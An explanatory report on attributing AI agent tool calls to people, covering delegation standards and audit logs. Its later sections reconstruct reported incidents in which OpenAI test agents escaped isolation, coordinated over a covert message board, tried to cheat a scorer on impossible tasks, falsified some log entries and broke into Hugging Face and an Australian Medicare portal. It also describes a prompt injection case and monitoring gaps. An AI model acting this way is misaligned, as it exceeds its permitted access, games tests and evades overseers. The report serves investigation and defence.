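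*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent the actor. Existing standards provide the `act` claim but no common profile for using it across different kinds of tokens, so two companies could both support delegation and still fail to recognise each other's agents. Prasad and colleagues deal with the path between several agents. They addressed their April version to one IETF working group and their June version to another, which suggests how early this work is.

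Surapani and colleagues compiled the status of the main documents on 16 August 2026. The table combines their list with the drafts described above.

| Document | Status | Contribution to linking a call to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693) | Published standard | Identifies user and agent in one token |
| OAuth 2.1 | Working-group draft, March 2026 | Provides the basis for MCP authorization |
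| MCP authorization | Project specification, July 2026; optional | Gives each tool server its own token |
| MCP trace context | Part of the July 2026 version; optional | Carries the trace ID to the tool server |
| AI Agent Authentication and Authorization | Individual draft, July 2026 | Preserves the user's context through delegation, for access decisions and audit |
| OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation | Individual draft, April 2026 | Standardises how tokens represent the actor |
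| Verifiable Actor Chains | Individual draft, June 2026 | Preserves the path through several agents |
| NCCoE concept paper | Concept paper, 2026 | Identifies gaps |

The last entry is a paper from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of the American standards agency NIST. According to Surapani and colleagues, the NCCoE observes that companies' audit systems weren't designed for agents that delegate to other agents. The paper describes this problem but is not a standard that a company could implement.

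MCP leaves the details of the authorization server to whoever runs it, so a company can include Ana in its tokens, as in the example above, but doesn't have to. Two companies can therefore both follow the specification, and only one of them may be able to identify the user from the tool server's log. The reviewers rate MCP authorization as only a partial solution to attribution because the human sponsor "is not carried in the token". That claim is somewhat too strong, since a token can include the sponsor.

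### Products in 2026

The large cloud companies already sell ways to give an agent its own identity. In Amazon Bedrock Agents, which Surapani and colleagues examined most closely, an agent runs under a service role. Amazon's systems verify this identity and can attribute every call to it, but it does not include the person the agent is acting for. When one agent calls another, it uses the full permissions of its role, which are not narrowed to what the user delegated.

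The reviewers nevertheless rate Bedrock Agents higher than MCP for attribution ("substantial" versus "partial"). They are rating how well the platform establishes which software acted. If Ana and Ben use the same agent, Bedrock's service role is no better than a shared service account for telling which of them was behind a query. The reviewers based their ratings on official documentation and specifications and did not test running systems.

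Google's Vertex AI ties a credential to each tool, and Microsoft's Azure gives a program a managed identity with permissions that depend on its role. The reviewers, who discuss both only briefly, say they follow the same pattern as Bedrock, with a verified platform identity but no representation of the human. In May 2025, Microsoft also announced a preview of Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own identities in a company's directory. The company can use this identity to tell which agent acted, but it still needs delegation or a user field to tell whom the agent acted for.

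Amazon recommends more than the service role. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* aims for every tool call to carry both the agent's identity and the original user's context through the authorization process. At the second of its five maturity levels, each agent has its own identity. At the third, tool calls pass through Amazon's AgentCore Gateway, which checks an OAuth credential when a call arrives and then authenticates separately to the tool. A company at this level could therefore still lose Ana's name between the gateway and the tool, just as it could between the tool server and the database. At the fourth, the gateway also checks each call against rules that can depend on identity.

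The link is weakest when the agents belong to different companies. Surapani and colleagues consider a hypothetical case in which an agent at one company passes part of a task to an agent at another, and the two companies share no identity provider or log store. Each company can verify the program that contacted it, but they exchange nothing that can be traced to the person who made the request. The reviewers found no documented system that solves this. If Ana's agent gave the email to another company's mail agent, that company's log might identify only her employer's agent.

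## When does the link from an action to a person fail?

The link from a tool call to a person can fail in two ways. Attribution is missing when nobody can tell whom the agent was working for. It is misleading when the log correctly names that user, but the user didn't cause the action. Misleading attribution can do more harm because the record looks complete, so an investigator has no obvious reason to keep looking.

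### Calls that lead to no one

Suppose Ana schedules her agent to email suppliers about overdue invoices every Monday at 06:00. She isn't signed in then, and a five-minute token from her last session would have expired long ago. The company therefore needs either a longer-lived credential in her name or an account that belongs to the agent. If the job uses her credential, it stops when she leaves the company and IT closes her account, and someone will probably fix it by switching to the agent's account. The weekly emails are then no longer tied to any particular person. If IT forgets to cancel her credential, the log will still show Ana as the sender months after she left.

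The harness can reduce this problem by recording who created the schedule, who last changed its instructions and who is responsible for it now. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine recommends that every agent have a unique identity, a named owner, an approval record and a list of its credentials. The owner is responsible for the agent but may never have asked for a particular email it sent.

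The same problem arises in a milder form when an agent works for days on one request. Ana did make the request, but by Thursday the agent may be following a plan she has never seen. A record of her last instruction or approval would at least show how old the human input was.

Agents can also start other agents to do parts of a task. If these sub-agents inherit the parent's credential, the tool server can't identify which agent made a call. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion describes an extreme case, in which many of the company's research workloads used the same credential for Artifactory, the service that supplied agents with software packages. A log entry under that credential could have come from any of those workloads. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July, after agents had compromised the service. The agents had also created accounts,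 and on 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that had never belonged to a human.

In a shared thread, an action can be hard to tie to one person because several people may have contributed to the request. Suppose Ana asks for the overdue invoices in a group chat, Ben adds "leave out anything under 500", and their manager writes "go ahead". The conversation ID leads to all three. The manager's message triggered the email, but it makes no sense without the other two, so the harness should store the IDs of every message that contributed to the request. It also needs a rule for whose permissions the agent uses. If the agent uses those of whoever wrote last, Ben can ask for something he isn't allowed to see and wait for the manager to write anything in the thread.

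When a call reaches another organisation, that organisation may have only a network address and a software version as evidence of who made it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes identifiers, which are unique to one agent, from partial identifiers, which several agents can share, such as a version tag or a hash of the model's weights. If a supplier's log contains only "accounts-agent 2.3.0", the supplier can narrow the search to everyone who runs that release but can't trace the call to Ana.

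### The right name on the wrong action

Suppose every identifier is in place, but the planted instruction in the wording file tells the agent to email copies of the invoices to an outside address. The agent follows the instruction, and every check succeeds because its delegation token covers sending email. The log then records the email as sent on Ana's behalf, although she never asked for it.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a demonstration in which testers used instructions in an email to extract a user's sensitive information through Microsoft 365 Copilot, without the user's knowledge. Because Copilot works with the signed-in user's access, an audit log would attribute the retrieval to the victim.

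The link between an action and a person can fail even without an attacker. Ezell and colleagues also mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. In Ana's case, she asked only for a result, so if one supplier's email address is missing, the agent might decide to search the personnel files for a contact and write to someone's private address.

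Each explanation leads to a different person. If the outside address came from the wording file, the investigator needs to know who edited the file. If it appears nowhere in what the agent read, the agent's developer has more to explain than Ana does. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into system factors (such as training data), contextual factors (such as prompt injections) and cognitive errors (such as misunderstanding a request). They want investigators to have activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and information about the tools in order to tell these causes apart. An investigator could not do so from a log with only Ana's name and the tool's name.

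A planted instruction doesn't automatically clear Ana either. If she wanted to leak the invoices, she could add the instruction to the file herself and blame the agent. The file's edit history would then be better evidence than the agent's trace.

### Signed in, authorised, asked for

A reader could take "user=ana" in a log to mean that Ana was signed in (authentication), that she had authorised this kind of action (authorisation), or that she asked for this specific action (intent). Each claim needs more evidence than the one before.

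| Claim | Usual evidence | Extra evidence needed | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana was signed in | Her ID in the token | The sign-in record, with the device and method | Someone else was using her session |
| Ana authorised this kind of action | The token's scope | The consent or rule behind the scope, and the version in force at the time | The scope covers far more than she had in mind |
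| Ana asked for this action | None in the token | Her instruction, what the agent read, and her approval of the final call | She approved it without reading it |

Even the claim that Ana authorised the action is often doubtful. An administrator may have granted the scope to everyone in accounts, in which case the company authorised the action and Ana had permission only because of her job. Infosecurity Magazine's article recommends that a policy layer outside the model make each authorisation decision and record it with the policy version, the relevant inputs and any human approval. Such a record would not show that Ana wanted the email unless the policy required her to approve it.

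An approval record can provide that evidence if it covers the exact call. For Ana's email, it might look like this:

```
APPROVAL   id=apr_3310  user=ana  call=call_8Rk7
           shown=09:14:21  approved=09:14:38
           content_hash=7c1e..a902

EMAIL      call=call_8Rk7  sent=09:14:39
           content_hash=7c1e..a902
```

The software computes the hash from the recipients, the text and any attachments. Since the two hashes match, the email that left the company is the one Ana approved. If the agent had added a recipient after 09:14:38, the hashes would differ. Ana approved the email 17 seconds after it was displayed, which is long enough to read a short email, whereas half a second would suggest that she clicked without looking.

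The company also has to keep a copy of what the screen displayed. If the prompt read only "Send email to suppliers?", Ana approved the general idea of the email but not its contents. Requests can also be vague. "Sort this out with the suppliers" might include offering them a discount, and no log can show whether Ana meant that.

### How OpenAI found out that its agents had attacked Hugging Face

When an agent acts on another organisation's systems, even finding the right company can be hard. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events and could describe much of what the attacker had done. But its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company did not know which model had powered the agents, or even whether the model was commercially hosted or freely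 available.

The account names in the evidence belonged to other people, so anyone who relied on them alone would have accused the wrong people. According to OpenAI's report, the agents used access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. They stored stolen credentials and attack files in the account of an uninvolved user at a company the report calls Organization 1. They also ran code inside a container that belonged to a customer of the cloud provider Modal.

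On 30 July, Hugging Face corrected what it had written about a third party, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. An unknown outsider had set up the server that the agents exploited and labelled it "CyberGym", the name of a public benchmark. The maintainers of ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running, had played no part in OpenAI's deployment.

OpenAI's report describes how the company made the connection:

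1. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.
2. On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual identity-related calls involving Artifactory. Staff linked the activity to a run of ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They saw no connection to Hugging Face.
3. The investigators traced a file from an earlier run to the account at Organization 1 and concluded that the agents had been using it as a staging area.
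4. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the files from that account and contacted Hugging Face again.
5. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its own intrusion. It also reported that the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory service and the same Organization 1 account had turned up in its investigation.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the first contact to 16 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI. The later technical report and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) date it to 17 July. Both date the discovery to 20 July.

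The three matches differ in strength. According to the report, the shared credentials made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident, which is a fair reading because two intruders can steal the same credential. The hostname is much better evidence because it belonged to a service inside OpenAI's research environment. The staging account then linked the files OpenAI had found to the intrusion Hugging Face had seen.

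Neither company could have made this match from its own logs alone. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) says its security team discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the activity on OpenAI's own systems, but the second exchange with Hugging Face revealed where else the agents had been. The report doesn't specify when Hugging Face first noticed the hostname. If it was before 16 July, a direct question to OpenAI might have led to the match several days earlier.

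The intrusion was traced to OpenAI and a set of evaluation runs. OpenAI can presumably tell which employees started those runs, but they had asked for a test in an isolated environment, and OpenAI describes what the agents did as unintended. Naming one of those employees as the person behind the intrusion would also be misleading.

### The Services Australia case

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Unlike Hugging Face, the agency apparently did not know that someone had broken in. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned of the breach from its own records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian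 inquiry*, he agreed that it "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't emailed the agency.

Published reports give different dates for the access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated it to 18 June, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents that the government tabled in parliament, puts it at around 4 or 5 am on 19 June, eastern Australian time. Both can be right, because that was still 18 June in UTC, which many logs use. An investigator who searched a local-time log for 18 June would look at the wrong day.

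| Event | Eastern Australian time |
|---|---|
| The agent gets into the portal | 19 June, around 4–5 am |
| OpenAI has documented the incident by this date | 12 August |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September, 2:42 am |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September, 2:12 pm |
| The agency confirms the vulnerability | 15 September |

The agency therefore heard about the access 83 days after it happened, and at least 29 days after OpenAI had documented it. Albanese confirmed the September date, complaining that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all" (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, so nobody read it for a day and a half.

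OpenAI's email also shows why the portal's records would have been of limited help. The agent had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface without an account or password, so there was no user name to log. The portal could have recorded the requests, their times and a network address, but connecting them to an agent and its task would have required OpenAI's records. OpenAI said in the email that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials, and offered the agency supporting evidence.

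None of the three claims about a user is true here. Nobody had signed in to the portal or had permission to read the non-public files, and the task was only to research spending. Whoever wrote the task is connected to the breach only in the way that Ana is connected to an email she never requested.

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to establish more facts first, and that it now notifies the affected party even when it doesn't fully understand what happened. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he said OpenAI had alerted the state of New South Wales to a more recent case within 48 hours. That is a large improvement, but the affected organisation still relies on notice from the company whose agent was responsible.

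### Identifiers that outsiders can read

Several researchers have proposed that agents carry identifiers that whoever they interact with can read. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes an identifier attached to some of an agent's outputs, such as its requests to tools and services. A unique identifier can link an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer (the organisation that runs the agent). *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, much as each aircraft of the same model has its own. According to the paper, IDs are most justified where agents can have large effects, such as when they make payments or, like Ana's agent, contact real people.

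IDs could also help someone respond to an incident. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares them to the process IDs in an operating system, which let an administrator stop one program without shutting down the rest. With an ID, a supplier who received strange emails could ask Ana's company to stop the agent that sent them.

The main objection to IDs is privacy. If every site that Ana's agent visits can read the same ID, the sites' operators can combine their records to track what she does. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could steal IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users.

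One reply is that outsiders don't need Ana's name, only a reference that her company can look up. The supplier might see this:

```
agent=ag_60f2c1   deployer=company.example   contact=agents@company.example
```

Ana's company would keep a private table linking `ag_60f2c1` to her conversation and consult it when someone reports a problem. *Visibility into AI Agents* also describes identifiers that only certain parties can see. If the agent gets a new ID for each session, two sites can't use the ID to tell that they have dealt with the same person.

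This reply resolves most of the objection for a large employer, but it is weaker for a firm of three people, where the company's name nearly identifies the user. Changing IDs often also makes it harder for a site to block a misbehaving agent, which can return under a new one. The victim still has to wait for the deployer to look up the ID and answer honestly.

Such an ID would probably have done little for Hugging Face if the agents had been responsible for attaching it. They were using other people's tokens and relaying traffic through other people's services, and they had no reason to add an ID. Websites could refuse traffic without one, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges that this is difficult for services that also serve humans and ordinary software. A public statistics portal, for example, has to accept visitors using a plain web browser.

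The deployer could instead add the ID at the edge of its own network, where the agent can't omit it unless it finds another route out. If OpenAI had done this for the agent that reached the Medicare portal, and the traffic had passed through that point, the agency's log could have contained OpenAI's name from the first request, but someone at the agency would still have had to notice that something was wrong.

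## How well were the agents' actions in the Hugging Face intrusion reconstructed?

In July 2026, the agents in OpenAI's run of the ExploitGym test were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Many had tasks that were impossible as set, and they looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for each other, got onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

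Three reconstructions followed. Hugging Face published a technical timeline in late July, which ran to 23 pages when printed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). On 26 August, OpenAI released a 37-page technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page report, according to Fortune. The three groups worked from different evidence, so readers can check some of their findings against each other.

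### Hugging Face's view from the victim's side

Hugging Face's own platform logs recorded what reached its servers. While it was stopping the intrusion, the company also retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside sandbox where they had run much of the campaign. The sandbox was a Modal customer's isolated environment for running code. According to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face mapped the sandbox logs to shell commands and test submissions, and matched these with entries in its own logs.

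Comparing the two sources could reveal gaps in either one. For example, if a platform entry has no matching command, the command may be in the part of the sandbox logs that Hugging Face never received.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, which it grouped into about 6,280 clusters. They run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, a period of 107 hours and 46 minutes. That is an average of about 163 actions an hour, or one every 22 seconds. The pace was very uneven, as the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* make clear:

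| Day | Recovered actions | Actions per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 176 |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 47 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 320 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 162 |
| 13 July, until 14:14 | 1,130 | 79 |

At one minute per action, one person would need over twelve days without a break to read all 17,600 actions. Ten analysts on eight-hour shifts would need almost four days. They would also have to make sense of encrypted material, most of which Hugging Face deciphered with the help of a language model.

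Hugging Face used language models mainly for speed. The models went through the full log to build a timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models through their providers' APIs. The requests contained large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safety filters blocked them because the filters couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It ran the model on its own servers, which also kept the credentials in the logs from going to an outside company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model tested and ready before they need it.

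The claim of "hours" comes from the 16 July disclosure, so it covers the initial analysis and not the detailed timeline, which took until 27 July. Neither the disclosure nor the summary gives an error rate for the models' work. Matching against the platform logs offers some protection against invented actions, which would normally have no matching entry. It offers much less protection against a model misreading the purpose of a real action.

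The figure of 17,600 is also a minimum, because Hugging Face had only some of the sandbox logs and the agents had other routes. OpenAI's technical report describes a private file that agents downloaded twice, once through the sandbox and once through a service inside OpenAI. Hugging Face also could not see how the agents had escaped from OpenAI's test environment. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, praised the timeline's detail but noted that OpenAI still had to explain the escape.

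### METR and Redwood's investigation inside OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research both study the risks of advanced AI. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is unusually open about how they worked and what went wrong.

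The investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI defined the period to investigate, supplied the data and could redact non-public information. It allowed the investigators to publish thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while their private report contained more than a hundred. METR took no payment. The investigators acknowledge that they considered future cooperation from AI companies when negotiating the text, but they stand by their substantive claims.

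Wijk and colleagues had two main sources. One was a copy of the message board that the agents had improvised in Artifactory, the package service. The copy had about 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files, with an average of about 180 per file. They identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages, and they believe the entries they couldn't classify contain a few thousand more, so they give a total of over 70,000 messages and files.

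The other source was about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning. Most were very long, and many ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words).

### How complete were the transcripts?

The investigators initially had fewer than 1,300 transcripts. On the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 and then about 200 more, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. To find out how much this set covered, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts in which agents had written them. They could trace three of the 15 messages that concerned the attack on Hugging Face.

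OpenAI then searched more thoroughly and traced six of the fifteen. It also repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and concluded that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it used a much simpler search for every transcript from the test that mentioned the message board. This returned 1,196, some of which the investigators already had.

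Nothing in the 285 transcripts showed that most of the activity was missing from them. Wijk and colleagues could measure the gap only because they had the message board as a second source. Anyone who receives logs from another company could run into the same problem.

Because transcripts were missing, they had also mistaken the word "PHASEONE", which appeared all over the board, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on the third visit that it was usually the name of an agent, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified tool-call entries. The falsifications they found were all small-scale.

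With the larger set, they repeated the test on a new sample of 100 messages:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact tool call that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the exact tool call | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

(The report's own breakdown of the middle group adds up to seven, which would make 101 messages.)

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of it. Finding 93 in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true share between about 86% and 97%, so "a bit over 90%" is a fair central estimate. Finding 99 is compatible with a share slightly below 95%, so "well over 95%" is a little more confident than this sample can support.

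Most of the missing activity seems to come from transcripts that stop too early or have gaps left by container resets. A reset returned the container, the isolated environment in which an agent's commands ran, to an earlier state. This erased the recent part of the transcript and of the agent's own memory, but not the messages the agent had posted on the board. One agent puzzled in its reasoning over messages it had apparently written but couldn't remember sending. A separate calculation estimated that resets erased the record of 3–4% of the agents' activity after they had found the board, which fits the tracing results.

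The 90% figure applies only to the message board. Agents also exchanged files and messages elsewhere. OpenAI's final search would have missed an agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever mentioning the board. Wijk and colleagues think only a small minority of the communication took place outside the board.

### Estimating when each action happened

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators it couldn't reconstruct these timestamps with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them.

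Their method relied on moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for example because it ran a command that prints the date or received a web response with a timestamp. A script collected these moments and spread the entries between them evenly. With invented numbers, it works like this:

```
entry 400   a command prints the time        10:00:00   known
entry 450   the agent posts a message        10:05:00   estimated
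entry 500   a web response contains a time   10:10:00   known
```

Entry 450 is halfway between the two known entries, so its estimated time is halfway between theirs. But if a single command before it took eight of the ten minutes, the agent actually posted the message at about 10:09.

To test the method, the investigators hid a known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. Over about 139,000 such cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. This test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster, and a time is easier to estimate when a known one is close by.

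OpenAI then retrieved exact times for 20 actions. The script's times were correct to within a few seconds for the ten it had treated as known, and to within a few minutes for the ten it had estimated. This is reassuring, but the sample is small. If one estimate in five were badly wrong, a random sample of ten would still contain no bad ones about 11% of the time.

These estimates are good enough to establish the day, and usually the hour, when something happened. They wouldn't be good enough to match a tool call to an entry in a busy database log. If Ana's agent shared an account with ten others that each sent a query every three seconds, a window of 12 seconds on either side of the estimate would contain about 80 of the other agents' queries, and half the time it wouldn't contain Ana's.

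It is unclear even when an agent first succeeded in running commands on a Hugging Face server. Wijk and colleagues estimate around 16:00 UTC on 11 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of its technical report, quotes an agent that noted its success at 17:24:54. This may have been a different agent, its clock may not have been in UTC, or the estimate may be off by more than an hour. A timestamp on each tool call would have settled this.

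### The work and the errors of the AI analysts

Three people couldn't read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells to the public. They estimate that this used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. This is about $300 per transcript, though some of the credits were used to analyse the message board.

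OpenAI's filters for cybersecurity content at first hindered the investigators, just as other providers' filters had stopped Hugging Face. OpenAI then switched its filters off for them, which they call crucial. A victim without such an arrangement needs its own model.

The analysis agents searched the full set of transcripts twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, and scored every example from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-scoring examples and a random selection of the rest, and wrote up their findings. The analysis ran to well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but for several searches they did not have time to read much of the analysis.

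They describe a number of errors:

- An agent missed a large amount of data when it prepared a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.
- An agent reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- A search for cases in which an agent had considered alerting a human produced ten, of which only three to six were real.
- An agent summarised an episode in which one of the attackers had submitted a malicious code change under a harmless description, and did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the episode and thought that the first might have made it sound too serious, since the other attackers had approved the change.

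The error about the code change is the most worrying of these because it may reflect a consistent bias. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. If it does this consistently, the whole account will be too favorable to the agents, and analyzing more transcripts won't correct that. Missed files and invented differences can skew a result in any direction, so they may partly cancel out across many transcripts.

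GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the intrusion, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators found no deception in its analysis, but they doubt they would have noticed any. Having an unrelated model repeat part of the work would be a sensible check. Hugging Face avoided this problem by using GLM-5.2, although it had chosen that model for other reasons.

Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, and they say they couldn't have done the investigation in the time they had without AI. Both claims seem right. The AI was unreliable, but there were so many transcripts that the team would have had to leave most of them unread without it.

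### OpenAI's technical report

OpenAI's report covers the longest period of the three accounts. It starts on 8 May, when an agent in a training run first tried to misuse Artifactory to get onto the internet, and continues through the company's response in late July. It is also the only one to cover what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems between 13 and 19 July, which was outside METR and Redwood's remit.

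According to OpenAI, its agents ran code on 41 of the production servers Hugging Face uses to process datasets, gained full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, and OpenAI separately lists what GPT-5.6 Sol did.

OpenAI had part of the evidence well before the intrusion. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. The responders traced the activity to a run of the same test and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Staff had correctly identified what the agents were doing, but they didn't recognise how serious it was.

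OpenAI could also compare the message board with the test. Of the test's 898 tasks, there were 198 that none of the company's models had solved before the incident. In its summary, OpenAI reports that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. This is good evidence for the view, which Wijk and colleagues share, that impossible tasks drove the agents to look for ways to cheat.

The main weakness of OpenAI's report is that outsiders can't check it. It has no methods section, and it says that the security company CrowdStrike helped validate "key findings" without specifying which ones or how. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that the report, unlike METR's, contains essentially no verbatim model reasoning. OpenAI's summary does quote more than a dozen passages, though OpenAI selected them itself.

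OpenAI says in the summary that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitors weren't running on this test. For its review, the company had also used hindsight to improve its monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. Success on the same incident is therefore little evidence of how the monitor would handle a different one.

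### What each side could see

| | Hugging Face | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Its platform logs; some of the logs from the outside sandbox | About 1,300 transcripts; a copy of the message board | Its own security alerts, systems, transcripts and test data; files from an account that the agents had used |
| Period | 9–13 July | Mostly 7–13 July | 8 May to late July |
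| Clearest view of | The effects on Hugging Face's servers | The agents' reasoning and cooperation | The agents' tasks; the damage to OpenAI's own systems |
| Poorest view of | The agents' reasoning; activity that bypassed both the sandbox and its servers | Hugging Face's servers; everything after 13 July | Whatever only Hugging Face's logs recorded |

Hugging Face's count of 17,600 actions and METR and Redwood's count of 70,000 messages and files measure different things, so they can't be used to compare how much the agents acted with how much they communicated. Hugging Face counted steps in an attack, such as commands. Wijk and colleagues counted what the agents had posted for each other, and much of that had nothing to do with Hugging Face. They estimate that even on the afternoon of 11 July, when the attack was well under way, about 40% of the messages and files concerned something else.

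Neither figure is a count of tool calls. An agent can use one tool call to start a program that keeps working for hours, and that would count as one call however many messages the program posted. For example, a background program posted one of the 100 traced messages about three and a half hours after the last entry in the agent's transcript.

### Which conclusions are firm?

The timing of the attack is well established to the day. Hugging Face recovered more actions from 11 July than from any other day, and messages on the board peaked that day too. Both counts fell on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents had stopped at about 01:30 UTC that morning, but couldn't determine why. Both reconstructions put the end of the attack on 13 July. Wijk and colleagues had read Hugging Face's timeline, but they counted messages in OpenAI's data, so the agreement is evidence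 that the dates are right.

The agents' messages to each other survive, and people have read many of them, so it is equally clear that a large number of agents worked together. Hugging Face would have found this much harder to establish from its side. Its timeline summary refers to "the agent" in the singular. That may only be a manner of speaking, but hundreds of agents working through one sandbox can easily look like a single attacker.

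The exact number of agents that took part in the attack is less certain. About 1,200 agents used the board, and a simple text search can find most of them. The figure of about 700 participants depends on the judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol. It includes agents that only helped to prepare the attack, for example by looking for exposed Hugging Face credentials, and some that may have joined in only briefly.

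The accounts disagree on some details, such as how many working Hugging Face credentials an agent found on 10 July. Wijk and colleagues report two, while OpenAI reports 14. OpenAI's number is probably more accurate, because its security staff had to list the credentials so that their owners could replace them, whereas Wijk and colleagues mention the number in passing.

The agents' motive is harder to determine. Hugging Face believes they wanted to steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Many agents already had the answers but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's summary mentions both motives.

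Wijk and colleagues have the better evidence of the agents' motive, because they could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from commands. Hugging Face reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with this test or a similar one. The record of that access would be the same whether an agent opened the datasets to find solutions or to learn about the scorer.

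Still, the investigators read only a small part of that reasoning themselves, and AI analysts selected most of that part. The investigators also couldn't test their explanation by rerunning the main model under different conditions, because OpenAI had locked the model away after the incident. OpenAI says its own researchers had no access to it either.

The least certain conclusions are about what did not happen. Hugging Face says that the agents accessed no other customer content. Wijk and colleagues saw no agent succeed in deleting messages from the board, or try to warn a human. These statements may well be true, but they rest on incomplete records. Hugging Face had only part of the sandbox logs, and almost a tenth of the activity on the board was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI also copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored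 it.

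## What do complete tool logs still leave out?

Suppose Ana's company accurately records every tool call with its arguments, result and the user's name. An investigator may still not know everything a call did, what was in the agent's context at the time, or why the agent made the call. Wang and colleagues, who surveyed 90 studies of agent logs, likewise conclude that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence.

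### One entry, hundreds of operations

The missing detail about effects matters most when a tool runs code. Suppose that some invoices are text files in a shared folder, in several currencies, and that Ana's agent writes a short Python script to add up the overdue ones. Its main part is:

```
total = 0
for path in Path("/shared/invoices").rglob("*.txt"):
    text = path.read_text()
    if "OVERDUE" in text:
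        reply = requests.post(os.environ["CONVERTER_URL"], data=text)
        total += float(reply.text)
print(total)
```

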